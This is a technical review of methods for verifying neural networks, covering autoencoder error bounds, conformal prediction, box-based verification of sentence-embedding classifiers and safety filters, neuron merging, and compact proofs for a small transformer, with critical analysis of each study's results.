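Böing, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Quality Guarantees for Autoencoders via Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks*, compute an autoencoder's worst-case error over a region of inputs. They use a satisfiability solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. They write the autoencoder and the region as constraints, then add the condition that some number in the output differs from the corresponding number in the input by more than ε. Any solution is an input with an error above ε. If there is no solution, ε is a proven upper limit on the error across the region. Repeating this with different values of ε narrows the worst-case error to any desired accuracy.

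A toy network from the paper compresses two numbers to h = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and reconstructs them as (2h, −2h). If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the worst case is (1, −1), which the network reconstructs as (4, −4), an error of 3 in each number. The solver would find an input with an error above 2 but none with an error above 4, and the search would converge on 3.

Böing and colleagues trained small networks, with 35 inputs, five ReLUs in the middle and 35 outputs, on artificial sine curves and on heartbeat recordings, cut into windows of 35 measurements. In regions around typical curves, the worst-case errors were between 0.27 and 0.42 for the sine curves and between 0.77 and 1.45 for the heartbeats, to an accuracy of 0.025. Random sampling underestimated these errors by 12% to 40%.

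They also used these bounds to check whether the autoencoder could confuse two types of heartbeat, and could rule this out in only one of the four time windows.

Part of the measured error may be harmless, since autoencoders often remove noise. If the region includes noisy versions of a curve and the autoencoder returns the clean curve, the removed noise counts as error. A more serious limitation is that the method of Böing and colleagues, with the general-purpose solver Z3, cannot handle a problem the size of MNIST, as they state themselves. The search covers the full input space, so the smaller latent space does not make it faster.

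In *Safety and Robustness Verification of Autoencoder-Based Regression Models using the NNV Tool*, Pal and Johnson (2022) study an autoencoder that cleans up a sensor signal before it reaches a controller. NNV (Neural Network Verification) computes a set that contains every output a network can produce for a given set of inputs. Pal and Johnson applied it to a five-layer autoencoder and signals of 100 measurements, adding one spike to each signal as a fault, and checked whether the output stayed close to the original signal.

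In the paper's example, the output stayed within a tolerance of 0.0389 at all 100 points. It stayed within a tolerance of 0.0233 at 95 points, and the largest deviation was 1.55 times that tolerance. The paper describes work in progress. It leaves out classifiers on the grounds that a classifier built on an encoder works much like any other.

Dathathri and colleagues studied a larger network, a variational autoencoder for MNIST whose decoder has about 10,000 activations. For about half of 100 test digits, they proved that the decoded image stays within a distance of 6.4 of the original when every latent number shifts by up to half its standard deviation. These proofs cover only latent codes near those of the tested digits, so they do not limit the error for new images. The limit is also loose, since 6.4 is the median distance from a digit to the nearest digit with a different label.

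### Statistical bounds on the gap

Conformal prediction replaces the worst-case bound with one that holds for most inputs. The method measures the gap between two models on k random samples and sorts the gaps from smallest to largest. For a failure rate α, the bound is the gap with rank (k + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 60 samples and α = 0.05, the bound is the 58th smallest gap. A new random sample is equally likely to take any of the 61 ranks, so its gap stays within the bound with a probability of at least 58/61, or about 95%.

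The method does not require knowing L or how the gaps are distributed. However, the new sample and the old ones must be independent draws from the same distribution, or at least exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information (*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, 2024).

Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, apply this to controllers that use camera images. They train small networks to imitate the controller from a few physical quantities, such as position and speed, instead of the image. They verify these networks with standard tools. They then measure how far the real system's path differs from the small network's on 60 random runs per region, and enlarge the verified set of paths by the conformal bound. The table compares this method with applying conformal prediction to the image controller alone, on three standard control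 tasks. Geng and colleagues use simulations to determine which starting cells are actually safe.

| Task | Safe cells verified, with stand-ins | Safe cells verified, without stand-ins | Verified cells that were safe, with stand-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 79.4% | 65.6% | 99.9% |
| Mountain car | 72.1% | 46.9% | 97.9% |
| Cartpole | 74.5% | 67.0% | 100.0% |

The stand-ins help, and the share of correct verdicts stays above the promised 95%. But the paper's theorem is too strong. It gives a 95% probability that the enlarged set contains all the real system's paths, whereas the conformal bound covers only the path from one randomly chosen start. If 4% of starts always produce a gap larger than the bound, the bound can still be valid even though the set never contains every path. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that sampling from a fixed distribution weakens the exhaustive guarantee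 of formal verification.

A better surrogate model generally gives a narrower bound, as *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2020) notes. *PCA-DDReach* (2025) reports that adding PCA makes this kind of error analysis considerably more accurate for high-dimensional systems.

In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) apply PCA to the outputs of networks that assign a class to every pixel of an image. For one set of street scenes, these networks produce over eight million scores per image. After compressing the scores, they move each result to the nearest point in the convex hull of earlier results and decode it. They then use conformal prediction to bound the difference between the decoded scores and the real ones, which measures the change in output directly.

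With 8,000 samples, the bound covers at least 99.9% of new samples with 99.7% confidence. The calculation took between 6 and 18 minutes on average, depending on the network. The guarantee applies to random changes to an image, but an attacker chooses changes deliberately. If one in a million permitted changes causes an error, a bound that covers 99.9% of permitted changes can miss all the ones that cause errors.

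The same approach could extend a proof about decoded images to real ones for an ordinary classifier. One would take 999 real images that encode into the region Z and measure how much the winning class's margin differs between each image and its reconstruction. If a verifier proves a margin greater than the 990th smallest difference for all images decoded from Z, a new real image from the same source and region gets the proven class with a probability of at least 99%. The 999 images need no labels. If labels are available, though, testing the classifier directly is about as informative and needs no decoder or verifier. If the classifier made no errors on the 999 images, one could be 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.3%.

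### Accounting for every input with the same latent point

In *Scalable Formal Verification via Autoencoder Latent Space Abstraction* (since retitled *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*), Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) avoid the reconstruction error by leaving the decoder out of the proof. They want to prove that a dynamical system, whose state changes from one time step to the next, reaches a goal without entering an unsafe region.

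In one example from Reed and colleagues, the state (x, y) changes to (x + y, 0.1x − y), and the encoder keeps only the sum z = x + y. The states (1, 1) and (2, 0) both have z = 2, but after one step their sums are 1.1 and 2.2, so the latent point does not determine what happens next. Reed and colleagues handle this by treating the next step as a set that must contain the outcomes of all states with the same latent point.

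They divide the latent space into cells and learn a model of the movement between cells, with a bound on the model's error. They conservatively enlarge the unsafe regions and shrink the goal. If every possible path from a cell reaches the goal safely, every original state that the encoder maps to that cell does too. The stated confidence is at least 99.99%, but it depends on assumptions about how smooth the system is and on having enough data to learn an accurate model.

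The largest test used a simulated robot with 26 inputs, 24 of them distance readings, which the encoder compressed to two numbers. The method verified about 48% of the latent space. In a smaller test with six inputs and no obstacle, it verified the entire latent space. An attempt in the original space took longer and verified only states already in the goal.

For a classifier, the set of possible next states would become the set of classes that F assigns to the inputs encoded in a cell. If that set contained only one class, the method would prove that F assigns that class to every one of those inputs, whatever their reconstruction error. In the two-variable example, inputs from different classes share a latent point, so the method would correctly prove no such result.

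The method would be hard to extend to an unchanged image classifier. A cell contains every input the encoder maps to it, including adversarial examples and static, so someone would first have to define which inputs count. The model would also have to predict class scores from latent points with a proven error bound. Reed and colleagues can derive such a bound from a Lipschitz constant of the system, but the known bounds on this constant are often too loose to be useful for a large image classifier.

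## Verifying text classifiers on compressed sentence embeddings

Text classifiers are harder to verify than image classifiers because a sentence cannot be changed by an arbitrarily small amount, as an image can. To get a continuous space, researchers use a language model E to convert each sentence s into several hundred numbers, called its embedding. A small classifier N then classifies the embedding, so the whole system computes N(E(s)), with E serving as what this report has called a built-in encoder.

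The studies below verify only N, or just its last layer, because the language model is too large for the verifiers they use. They therefore prove statements about regions of the embedding space, and most points in that space are not the embedding of any sentence. The language models also come without a decoder, so we can't turn a point back into words to inspect it, as we can with a decoded image.

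### Boxes instead of balls

In *Why Robust Natural Language Understanding is a Challenge* (2022), Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues wanted to prove that a chatbot recognizes when a user asks whether it is a machine, which some laws require it to disclose. They used R-U-A-Robot, a public collection of such questions ("are you a chatbot") and similar sentences that need no disclosure ("is that the same thing as a robot?"). They counted ambiguous questions as positive, since an unnecessary disclosure does little harm. Sentence-BERT, a language model for comparing sentences, turned each sentence into 384 numbers.

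The usual robustness property was of little use here. The largest ball they could verify around a sentence had ε = 0.001, but the closest sentences in the collection are about 0.05 apart, so the ball probably contains no other sentence.

They therefore used boxes, each running in every coordinate from the smallest value in a group of embeddings to the largest. If three sentences had the embeddings (0.2, 0.5), (0.3, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.4), their box would run from 0.2 to 0.4 in the first coordinate and from 0.1 to 0.5 in the second. The convex hull would fit more tightly, but for 1,904 sentences in 384 dimensions the standard algorithm needs on the order of 1904¹⁹² steps.

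A box around all positive training sentences also contains some negative ones. Casadio and colleagues tried shrinking the box until it excluded the negative sentences, and splitting the sentences into clusters and drawing a box around each. They also rotated the data so that the axes follow the directions of greatest variance, which is essentially PCA with every component kept.

| Boxes | Positive test sentences inside | Negative test sentences inside |
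|---|---|---|
| One box | 74% | 7% |
| One box, rotated | 55% | 0.8% |
| One box, shrunk | 5% | 0% |
| One box, rotated and shrunk | 39% | 0% |
| 29 clusters | 15% | 0% |
| 4 clusters, rotated | 37% | 0% |

Rotation loses no information, yet it makes the boxes much more useful. Without it, shrinking leaves almost nothing.

### From 384 dimensions to 30

The verifier was ERAN, which encloses the possible activations of a network in simpler shapes. Casadio and colleagues tried 35 combinations of box, language model, network depth and training method, and ERAN verified none of the boxes in 384 dimensions, even with 500 clusters, or about four sentences per box. The networks correctly classified 95–96% of the test sentences and every positive sentence inside the boxes, so the difficulty was with the points between the sentences.

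One of their explanations is volume. The boxes have a reported volume of 6.6 × 10⁻³²⁰, which corresponds to a width of about 0.15 in each of 384 dimensions, whereas the balls that ERAN could verify are 0.002 wide. The corners of such a box are also far from its centre. In d dimensions the distance is 0.075√d, which is about 1.5 for d = 384 and 0.4 for d = 30. As with the boxes for built-in PCA, real inputs may never come close to the corners.

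They then used PCA to reduce the embeddings from 384 numbers to 30, and ERAN verified two small boxes, one containing six inputs and the other three. The inputs in each box were the same question with small typing differences, such as "who am i chatting with?" and "who am i chatting iwth?". Even these proofs succeeded only for networks with robust training, which either adds points from inside the boxes to the training data or searches the boxes for the points the network handles worst and trains on those.

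It is unclear how much PCA reduces accuracy, because the paper gives one figure, 95–96%, for all the networks and none for the 30-dimensional ones alone. As with projected smoothing, the proof holds however much an embedding changes in the 354 directions that PCA discards, even if the sentence's meaning changes too.

A simpler way to check typing errors is to run the misspelt strings through the complete system, which covers the language model as well as the classifier. Fewer than 1,300 strings differ from "who am i chatting with?" by one inserted, deleted or replaced letter or one swap of neighbouring characters, so a computer can test them all. Boxes would be more valuable for paraphrases, which nobody can list in full.

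### Boxes built from variants

In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) obtained much better results with boxes built from generated variants of each sentence. They made the variants by adding typing errors, changing words or tenses, or having a language model rephrase the sentence. They then drew a rotated box, which they call a semantic subspace, around the embeddings of the sentence and its variants. For example, "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" has six word-level variants, including "Can u tell me if you were a chatbot?", so its box encloses seven embeddings.

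Their classifier also takes 30 numbers as input, although the paper does not name the method used to reduce the embeddings to this size. It has a hidden layer of 128 neurons and classifies 93.6% of the R-U-A-Robot test sentences correctly. This accuracy is about two percentage points lower than in the 2022 study, but the networks differ in more than their inputs.

The table shows ERAN's results on the R-U-A-Robot data with ordinary training. The last column gives the share of newly generated variants that fall inside at least one region, whether or not ERAN verified that region.

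| Regions | Volume of each | Regions verified | New variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box around all positive sentences, shrunk | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0% | 51% |
| Cubes with ε = 0.05 | 10⁻³⁰ | 0% | 38% |
| Cubes with ε = 0.005 | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 89% | 2% |
| Boxes around word-level variants | 10⁻³⁰ | 2% | 48% |

The small cubes are easy to verify but contain hardly any new sentences. The boxes around variants contain more new sentences than cubes of similar volume, because they extend in the directions in which embeddings move when a sentence is reworded.

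The low share of verified boxes is partly due to ERAN. Marabou, a complete verifier, verified 12% of the word-level boxes for the same network. Adversarial training inside the boxes raised this to 45%, while test accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Adding the variants to the training data instead did not help.

The method worked better on a second dataset, which contains medical and non-medical questions from Reddit and is used to train classifiers to recognize medical queries that a chatbot should not answer. With a network trained on boxes built from rephrased medical queries, ERAN verified 57% of those boxes, Marabou 82% and αβ-CROWN, another leading verifier, 88%. Casadio and colleagues used only ERAN in 2022, so loose approximations may explain some of the failures in 384 dimensions too.

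In a final experiment, Casadio and colleagues combined typing errors, word changes and rephrasings by the language model Vicuna. With adversarial training, Marabou verified 22% of the boxes for the robot questions and 73% for the medical ones. On the robot questions, this training raised the share of positive test sentences that the classifier detected from 91% to 99%, but lowered the share of its positive answers that were correct from 96% to 85%.

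The paper reports that the verified boxes contain 22% of the variants of robot questions and 71% of the variants of medical ones. These figures are weak evidence about unseen paraphrases. The number of variants counted equals the number generated to build the boxes, so they are apparently the same variants. Most of them lie in their own sentence's box by construction, which would explain why the share of variants covered is so close to the share of boxes verified. The 48% in the table is better evidence that boxes contain new wordings, but it includes unverified boxes, and the new variants come from the same sentences as the boxes.

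### Boxes with the wrong sentences in them

As with SEVIN's regions, a box may contain sentences that do not match its label. With a box labelled "asks whether the chatbot is a machine", this can happen because a generated variant no longer means the same as the original sentence, or because the language model gives unrelated sentences similar embeddings.

The variants often change the original sentence's meaning. Two people compared 290 variants with the originals. For Vicuna's versions of the robot questions, one judged that 78% still deserved the original label and the other 70%, and they often disagreed about which ones. Among the medical queries, Vicuna rephrased "Hair loss!" as "Baldness is upon thee!". Casadio and colleagues therefore discarded variants whose embeddings differed too much in direction from the original's. This slightly increased the share of boxes they could verify,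 but the filter relies on the same language model that produces the embeddings, and that model's reliability is in doubt.

They also used variants of the negative sentences to count how many verified boxes contained a sentence from the other class. In the worst case there were three such boxes, which they report as 0.09% of all 3,400. Only about 740 had been verified, so the rate among verified boxes is closer to 0.4%. One box for robot questions contained "You a chump". Overall, 101 of 40,270 negative variants fell into a verified box, and for the medical data none did.

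These rates are low enough if the errors only make a chatbot occasionally disclose its nature without being asked, but someone looking for such sentences might find many more. The errors would be more serious if the verified label were "safe to answer", because a dangerous request inside the box would certainly get through.

### What is left to the language model

If N assigns class c to every point in a box B, then the whole system assigns class c to every sentence s with E(s) in B. This holds regardless of the language model's quality.

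But the proof doesn't identify those sentences. To find out whether it covers a new sentence, one has to compute the sentence's embedding, and one can then just run the small classifier on it. The proof also doesn't guarantee that a paraphrase's embedding will be inside the box. If a user hides the question in a long story, the embedding may be outside the box, and the classifier may then miss the question without contradicting the proof.

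Closing this gap would require a proof about E. Casadio and colleagues list earlier methods that verify transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, but only those with around a million parameters. They put the limit of the best general verifiers at tens of millions of parameters, while the basic version of BERT, a language model from 2018, has 110 million. Researchers have used randomized smoothing on language models with about a billion parameters, and they can use it to make statements about changes to the words themselves.

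Casadio and colleagues suggest placing a small verified classifier in front of a chatbot to send critical questions to a system with fixed rules. The classifier would still depend on an unverified language model for its embeddings.

### Safety filters

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) use boxes to verify filters that detect harmful prompts. They trained three toxicity classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and verified only the last step of each. This step computes a weighted sum w · x + b of the final activations x and converts it into a score between 0 and 1. A prompt counts as harmful if its score exceeds a threshold.

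For a step this simple, the lowest score in a box can be computed exactly by taking, in each coordinate, the end of the box that contributes less to the sum. With weights (2, −1), b = 0 and a box from 0 to 1 in the first coordinate and from 0 to 3 in the second, the minimum is 2 × 0 − 1 × 3 = −3. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of activations, so reducing their number isn't necessary for speed. Kezins and colleagues rotate the boxes to make them tighter but keep all the dimensions.

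They built boxes around the activations of 10,000 toxic prompts, either one large box or several smaller ones around clusters. In every set-up, for all three classifiers, the boxes contained a point that the classifier would let through. They call these points safety holes, but cannot produce a prompt that corresponds to any of them.

Here too, verification may fail because of the box rather than the classifier. Suppose the score is x₁ + x₂, the threshold is 0.5, and the known harmful prompts have activations (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both score 1, as does every point on the line between them, but their unrotated box also contains (0, 0), which scores 0. Rotating the box would fix this example, but a rotated box around thousands of prompts still has corners far from all of them.

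If the classifier's score is a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, the convex hull of the known harmful prompts is easy to check. The lowest score in the hull always occurs at one of those prompts, so if they all score above the threshold, the entire hull does too. Any counterexample in the box must then lie outside the hull. This check needs no verifier, but it also means that a proof over the hull adds little to testing the known prompts.

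Some boxes also contain harmless prompts, which a good classifier should let through. For GPT-2, the precision of the single box was only 56%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the single box contained only 23% of new harmful prompts, so even a successful proof would not have covered most of them.

Kezins and colleagues also fit a mixture of normal distributions to the harmful activations and calculate how much of its probability lies above the threshold. At the threshold that best balances missed prompts and false alarms, they report coverage of 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for BERT. These results hold for the fitted distributions, which real prompts may not follow. Counting how many new harmful prompts score above the threshold would estimate the detection rate without assuming a distribution, and would also test the language model.

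## Reducing the network instead of the input

The methods so far shorten the classifier's input to make verification faster. Input length is only part of the difficulty, since Parameshwaran and Wang could also verify some steering properties directly on the pixels. Much of the difficulty comes from the network itself. Other methods reduce the network, or the calculations about it, and still prove something about the original.

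### What makes verification slow

If a method divides the input region into a grid and checks every cell, the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. At the resolution Katz and colleagues used for the two quantities describing their aircraft, four quantities would need 268 million cells and eight would need about 7 × 10¹⁶. Splitting the region only where necessary takes less computation, but halving the range of every input once gives 32 pieces for five inputs and about 10²³⁶ for 784.

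Verifiers for larger networks usually split on neurons instead. For each ReLU, the verifier computes bounds on its input over the whole region. If both bounds have the same sign, the neuron acts as a linear function, and *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) calls it stable. Otherwise it is undecided, and the verifier must either enclose both cases in one rough approximation or split the problem in two. Splitting on u undecided neurons can produce up to 2ᵘ subproblems, so verifiers split only when the approximation is too rough to give an answer, a strategy known as branch and bound. The paper on *Reluplex* (2017), an early verifier for ReLU networks, reported that many neurons never need splitting.

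Apart from its effect on splitting, the number of inputs mainly affects the size of the first layer. A network with 784 inputs and seven layers of 250 neurons has about 575,000 parameters, of which 196,000 connect the inputs to the first layer. Cutting the inputs to ten would remove only a third of the parameters, and placing a decoder in front of the network would add more.

Input length also has an indirect effect, because small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the input of a first-layer neuron. A wider input range is more likely to include zero, so long inputs can leave more neurons undecided. PCA removes only part of this problem, because changes in its coordinates add up too.

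*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports what current tools can handle. In each task, a tool must prove a property or find a counterexample within a time limit. The average limit for each benchmark below is between 30 seconds and 17 minutes.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
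| Collision avoidance for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Generated images of a vehicle | 5 | 0.5–68 million | 20 of 21 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 400–800 | 60,000–262,000 | 62 of 62 |
| Digits and small photographs | 784 or 3,072 | 0.6 or 1.1 million | 152 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |

Tools solved nearly all tasks on networks with five inputs, even when the networks had millions of parameters, so having fewer inputs seems to help. But 3,072 inputs do not prevent tools from solving tasks. The CIFAR-100 result is better than it looks, because the benchmark's organizers had removed the tasks that a basic method could prove. The result for digits and small photographs is less impressive, because the tools found counterexamples in 127 of the 152 solved tasks and proofs in only 25.

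These benchmarks differ in too many ways to separate the effect of the inputs from that of the network. Six image classifiers that Kaulen trained to be easy to verify and contributed to the competition allow a better comparison. He ran αβ-CROWN, which won the competition, on 10,000 test images per classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For CIFAR-10 and changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, it timed out on 658 images with the standard network and 1,433 with a wider one, although both have 3,072 inputs. But when the networks were trained and tested for changes of up to 8/255, width made almost no difference (134 and 132 images).

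The clearest evidence comes from Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. It does this by turning stable neurons into undecided ones. One way to do so is to take a neuron whose output z always lies between 1 and 3 and write it as

z = 2 + max(0, z − 2) − max(0, 2 − z).

A single stable neuron has become two undecided ones, but the value, the inputs, the property and the correct answer are all the same. Any extra verification work must therefore come from the way the network computes its output.

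Verification can also get faster without compression. The ACAS Xu tasks originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all of them within a limit of 116 seconds per task.

### Merging neurons with a bounded error

Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, reduce the number of neurons in a network so that a proof about the smaller network also holds for the original. The reduction is possible because many neurons in a layer have almost the same output for every input in a small region.

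1. From the set of values that can reach the current layer, compute the smallest and largest possible output of each neuron in the next one.
2. Group neurons whose outputs always lie within a tolerance δ of a common value.
3. Delete the neurons in each group. Multiply their output intervals by their outgoing weights and add the result, which is also an interval, to the constants in the following layer.
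4. Continue through the smaller network. If all its possible outputs satisfy the property, so do those of the original.

The program starts by keeping very few neurons. If the proof fails, it tries again with more, and in the worst case it ends up with the original network.

Suppose one neuron's output h₁ lies between 0.98 and 1.00, another's output h₂ lies between 0.97 and 0.99, and the next layer computes 2h₁ − h₂ + 0.5h₃. Since 2h₁ lies between 1.96 and 2.00 and −h₂ lies between −0.99 and −0.97, their sum lies between 0.97 and 1.03. After the merge, the layer computes 0.5h₃ plus an unknown number in this interval. If h₃ lies between 0 and 1, the result lies between 0.97 and 1.53. A proof that the result always exceeds 0.9 also holds for the original network, because the interval includes every value the two deleted neurons could have contributed.

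However, the interval does not capture how the neurons' values vary together. If h₂ always equals h₁ − 0.01, their true contribution is h₁ + 0.01, which never falls below 0.99. The original result therefore always exceeds 0.98, but this cannot be proved from the reduced network.

Ladner and Althoff tested the method on 100 correctly classified images per experiment; the figures here are from the 2023 preprint. On three MNIST networks with two to six layers of 256 neurons, the method kept an average of 5% to 15% of the neurons when each pixel could change by up to 0.01, and the reduced networks were enough to verify every image. An earlier method that clustered similar neurons had to keep 80% to 90% of them to give formal guarantees.

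The next table shows the effect of the tolerance for two MNIST networks, each with six layers of 200 neurons, when each pixel can change by up to 0.005. The share of images verified is relative to the original network.

| Tolerance δ | Sigmoid neurons left | Images verified | ReLU neurons left | Images verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24% | 69% | 55% | 76% |
| 0.01 | 37% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
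| 0.005 | 42% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 64% | 100% | 56% | 100% |

With sigmoid neurons, a larger tolerance removes more neurons but makes more proofs fail. With ReLUs, the tolerance hardly affects the network's size, because most of the deleted neurons output exactly zero throughout the region. Deleting them causes no error and makes each step of the calculation faster. But these neurons were already stable and would never have required a split, so deleting them probably reduces the number of subproblems much less than it reduces the number of neurons.

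The method can also compress the input. Ladner and Althoff place two layers in front of the network that copy the image, then merge pixels of similar value in the copy. The 3,072 pixel values in a photograph of a truck fell into 21 groups. For a convolutional MNIST network, an average of 28 values remained out of 784, and the average computation time fell from 4.59 to 0.78 seconds. This is dimensionality reduction, but the groups differ for each image, and the proof accounts for everything that the compression discards, which a decoder-only analysis leaves out.

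The gains are smaller when the region is large and the inputs are few. In one ACAS Xu example, 61% of the neurons remained and the time fell from 7.4 to 4.2 seconds. A competing method had reduced the ACAS Xu networks to ten neurons, but its output intervals, though sound, had radii of up to 10¹⁷, which made them too wide to be useful.

A reduced network is valid only within the region used to construct it. Branch and bound can therefore reuse it for subproblems, but a new image usually needs a new reduction. The reported times are for one verifier, CORA, with and without merging, so they don't show that merging beats the fastest tools. CORA came sixth of 13 in the 2026 competition, and the description of its entry mentions splitting and a way of narrowing the input set, but not merging.

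### Pruning produces a different network

Pruning also removes neurons or weights, usually to save memory, but it provides no bound on the resulting error. In the two-neuron example, pruning might replace both outputs with the constant 1. The layer would then compute 1 + 0.5h₃, which is never below 1. A verifier could prove this for the pruned network, although the original can produce 0.99 even if the two neurons always move together.

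*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* makes the same objection to earlier attempts to exploit stable neurons. Some researchers trained networks to have more of them, and others replaced certain ReLUs with linear functions. In both cases the proof applies only to the modified network. The paper's method instead looks for stable neurons in the original network while the verifier runs. After a split, each subproblem covers a smaller set of inputs, so some neurons that were undecided for the whole region become stable.

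Like built-in PCA, pruning is therefore more useful to a developer, who can release the modified network, than to an auditor, who would need a proven limit on how much the output changes. It also may not make verification easier, since a network with half as many weights can have just as many undecided neurons.

### Letting the property decide what to discard

PCA discards information before anyone has stated a property to check. Model checking, a method that examines every state a system can reach, often starts with the property and leaves out whatever cannot affect it. For example, if a system contains a 10-bit counter that influences neither the property nor anything the property depends on, leaving out the counter can divide the number of states by 1,024 without changing the answer. Exact reductions like this are rare in neural networks, because almost every input has some influence on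 every output.

A verifier can still use the property to rule out inputs during the proof. *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) does this with zonotopes, which are sets described by a centre and a list of directions. Each direction has a multiplier between −1 and 1, and every choice of multipliers gives a point in the set. As the set passes through the network, the centre and directions change but the multipliers from the input remain, so a condition on the output can be translated into a condition on the input.

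In the paper's example, the input region is a square described by two multipliers, β₁ and β₂. The verifier encloses one of the outputs as 1 + β₁/2 − β₂/2, and values of 3/2 or more are unsafe. Only inputs with β₁ − β₂ ≥ 1 can be unsafe, and these form a triangle in one corner that covers an eighth of the square. The verifier discards the rest and repeats the calculation on the triangle. The approximations are usually tighter on a smaller region, so they may rule out more inputs. If no inputs remain, the property is proved.

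Koller and colleagues call the space of multipliers a latent space, but it usually has more dimensions than the input, because approximating a neuron can add another multiplier for the error. The method takes this error into account when it translates the condition, so it never discards an unsafe input. It needs no training data and has no reconstruction error. Koller and colleagues report that the method greatly reduces the number of subproblems and makes their tool competitive with the leading ones.

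αβ-CROWN gained a related technique in 2025, which removes parts of a subproblem that are already known to be safe. Its developers claim, in their entry in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, that this reduced both problem size and running time by more than half when they verified the stability of neural controllers.

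### Short proofs about a small transformer

The methods above prove properties of particular input regions. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all possible inputs. They aim for a short proof, measured by the number of arithmetic operations needed to carry it out. To shorten it, they work out what algorithm the model has learned, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability, and use this knowledge to skip calculations.

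They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has a single attention layer, which assigns a weight to every number in the sequence and uses these weights to combine information from them. On average, the models are right for 99.92% of sequences. There are only 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible sequences, so the researchers measured this accuracy exactly by running the models on all of them.

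The models give larger numbers more weight and then copy the number with the most weight. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight relative to the others by about 3.4. If the two largest numbers are 40 and 39, then 40 gets about 77% of their combined weight.

A 64 × 64 matrix determines most of this behaviour. It has a row for every possible last number in the sequence and a column for every number the model might attend to. The rows are almost identical, because the score depends on the number attended to and hardly at all on the last number. The matrix is therefore close to rank one, so it is nearly the product of a single column and a single row. Singular value decomposition (SVD), the calculation behind PCA, splits a matrix into rank-one parts and gives the size of each. Here the largest is about 7,800 and the next about 13. A rank-one approximation needs 128 numbers instead of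 4,096.

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies: checking every sequence, a "cubic" proof and 100 variants of a shorter, "sub-cubic" one. The names refer to how the amount of computation grows with the number of possible input values. The table shows averages over the 151 models, with the number of operations rounded to a power of two.

| Proof | Proven accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
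| Check every sequence | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic, low-rank attention matrix | 67.5% | 2²² |
| Sub-cubic, low-rank attention and direct-path matrices | 61.0% | 2²¹ |

Because attention averages over the sequence, the cubic proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the model is right on all such sequences that can be formed from the numbers in a more varied sequence, it is also right on that sequence. This reduces the number of operations by a factor of about four million and lowers the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points.

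The sub-cubic proofs handle only two numbers at a time and use the worst case for everything else, which can be far too pessimistic. Suppose y and z can each be 0 or 1. The expression 10y + (z − 10y) equals z, so its minimum is 0. Minimizing the two terms separately gives 0 and −10, for a total of −10. That total is impossible because y would have to be 0 in the first term and 1 in the second.

Gross and colleagues avoid much of this loss by moving the average of the second term over z into the first. The first term becomes 10y + (0.5 − 10y) = 0.5, and the second becomes z − 0.5, which has a minimum of −0.5. The two minima now add up to the correct answer, 0. This trick raises the average proven accuracy of the sub-cubic proof from 34.9% to 70.2%.

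### What the low-rank approximation gains and loses

The low-rank approximation avoids multiplying out the whole attention matrix, but a proof must also account for the remainder that the approximation leaves out. The proven accuracy depends heavily on how the researchers bound this remainder. It is 67.5% with a method that bounds how much the entries in each row can differ, but 28.4% with SVD alone. The choice of bound matters even more for the "direct path", which carries information from the last number to the output without attention. Its matrix has little effect on the model's answers, yet bounding its remainder by SVD alone reduces the proven accuracy to practically zero.

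At this scale, the approximation doesn't shorten the proof as a whole. The low-rank versions need 2²¹ or 2²² operations, about as many as the ordinary sub-cubic proof, because the matrix responsible for copying still has to be multiplied out in full. Gross and colleagues found no shortcut for that multiplication. Without one, compressing the attention matrix also wouldn't slow the growth in the total number of operations as models get larger.

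The experiment does show that the same type of proof establishes a larger share of a model's true accuracy when the model's attention matrix is closer to rank one. For the strategy with the clearest trend, the ratio of the matrix's largest singular value to its second largest explained about 41% of the variation between models. On the fitted line, the proven share is 54% at a ratio of 500 and 59% at 750. The proof length stays the same, so the difference reflects how well the rank-one approximation fits each model.

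Gross and colleagues therefore suggest using proofs to grade explanations of a model. If an explanation leaves out something important, the proof has to use the worst case for that part, and the proven accuracy falls. They also count the "unexplained dimensions", the numbers one still has to look up in the model after accepting the explanation. Checking every sequence leaves 2³⁰ unexplained dimensions, one for each of 64 possible answers to each sequence. The cubic proof leaves about 2¹⁴, and the sub-cubic ones leave 2¹² or 2¹³.

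Testing on random sequences gives more useful evidence of accuracy than the shorter proofs do. A proof that a model is right at least 70% of the time adds little when sampling suggests 99.9%. A bound on average accuracy over all sequences also doesn't show which ones the model gets wrong, so it gives no guarantee for a particular input.

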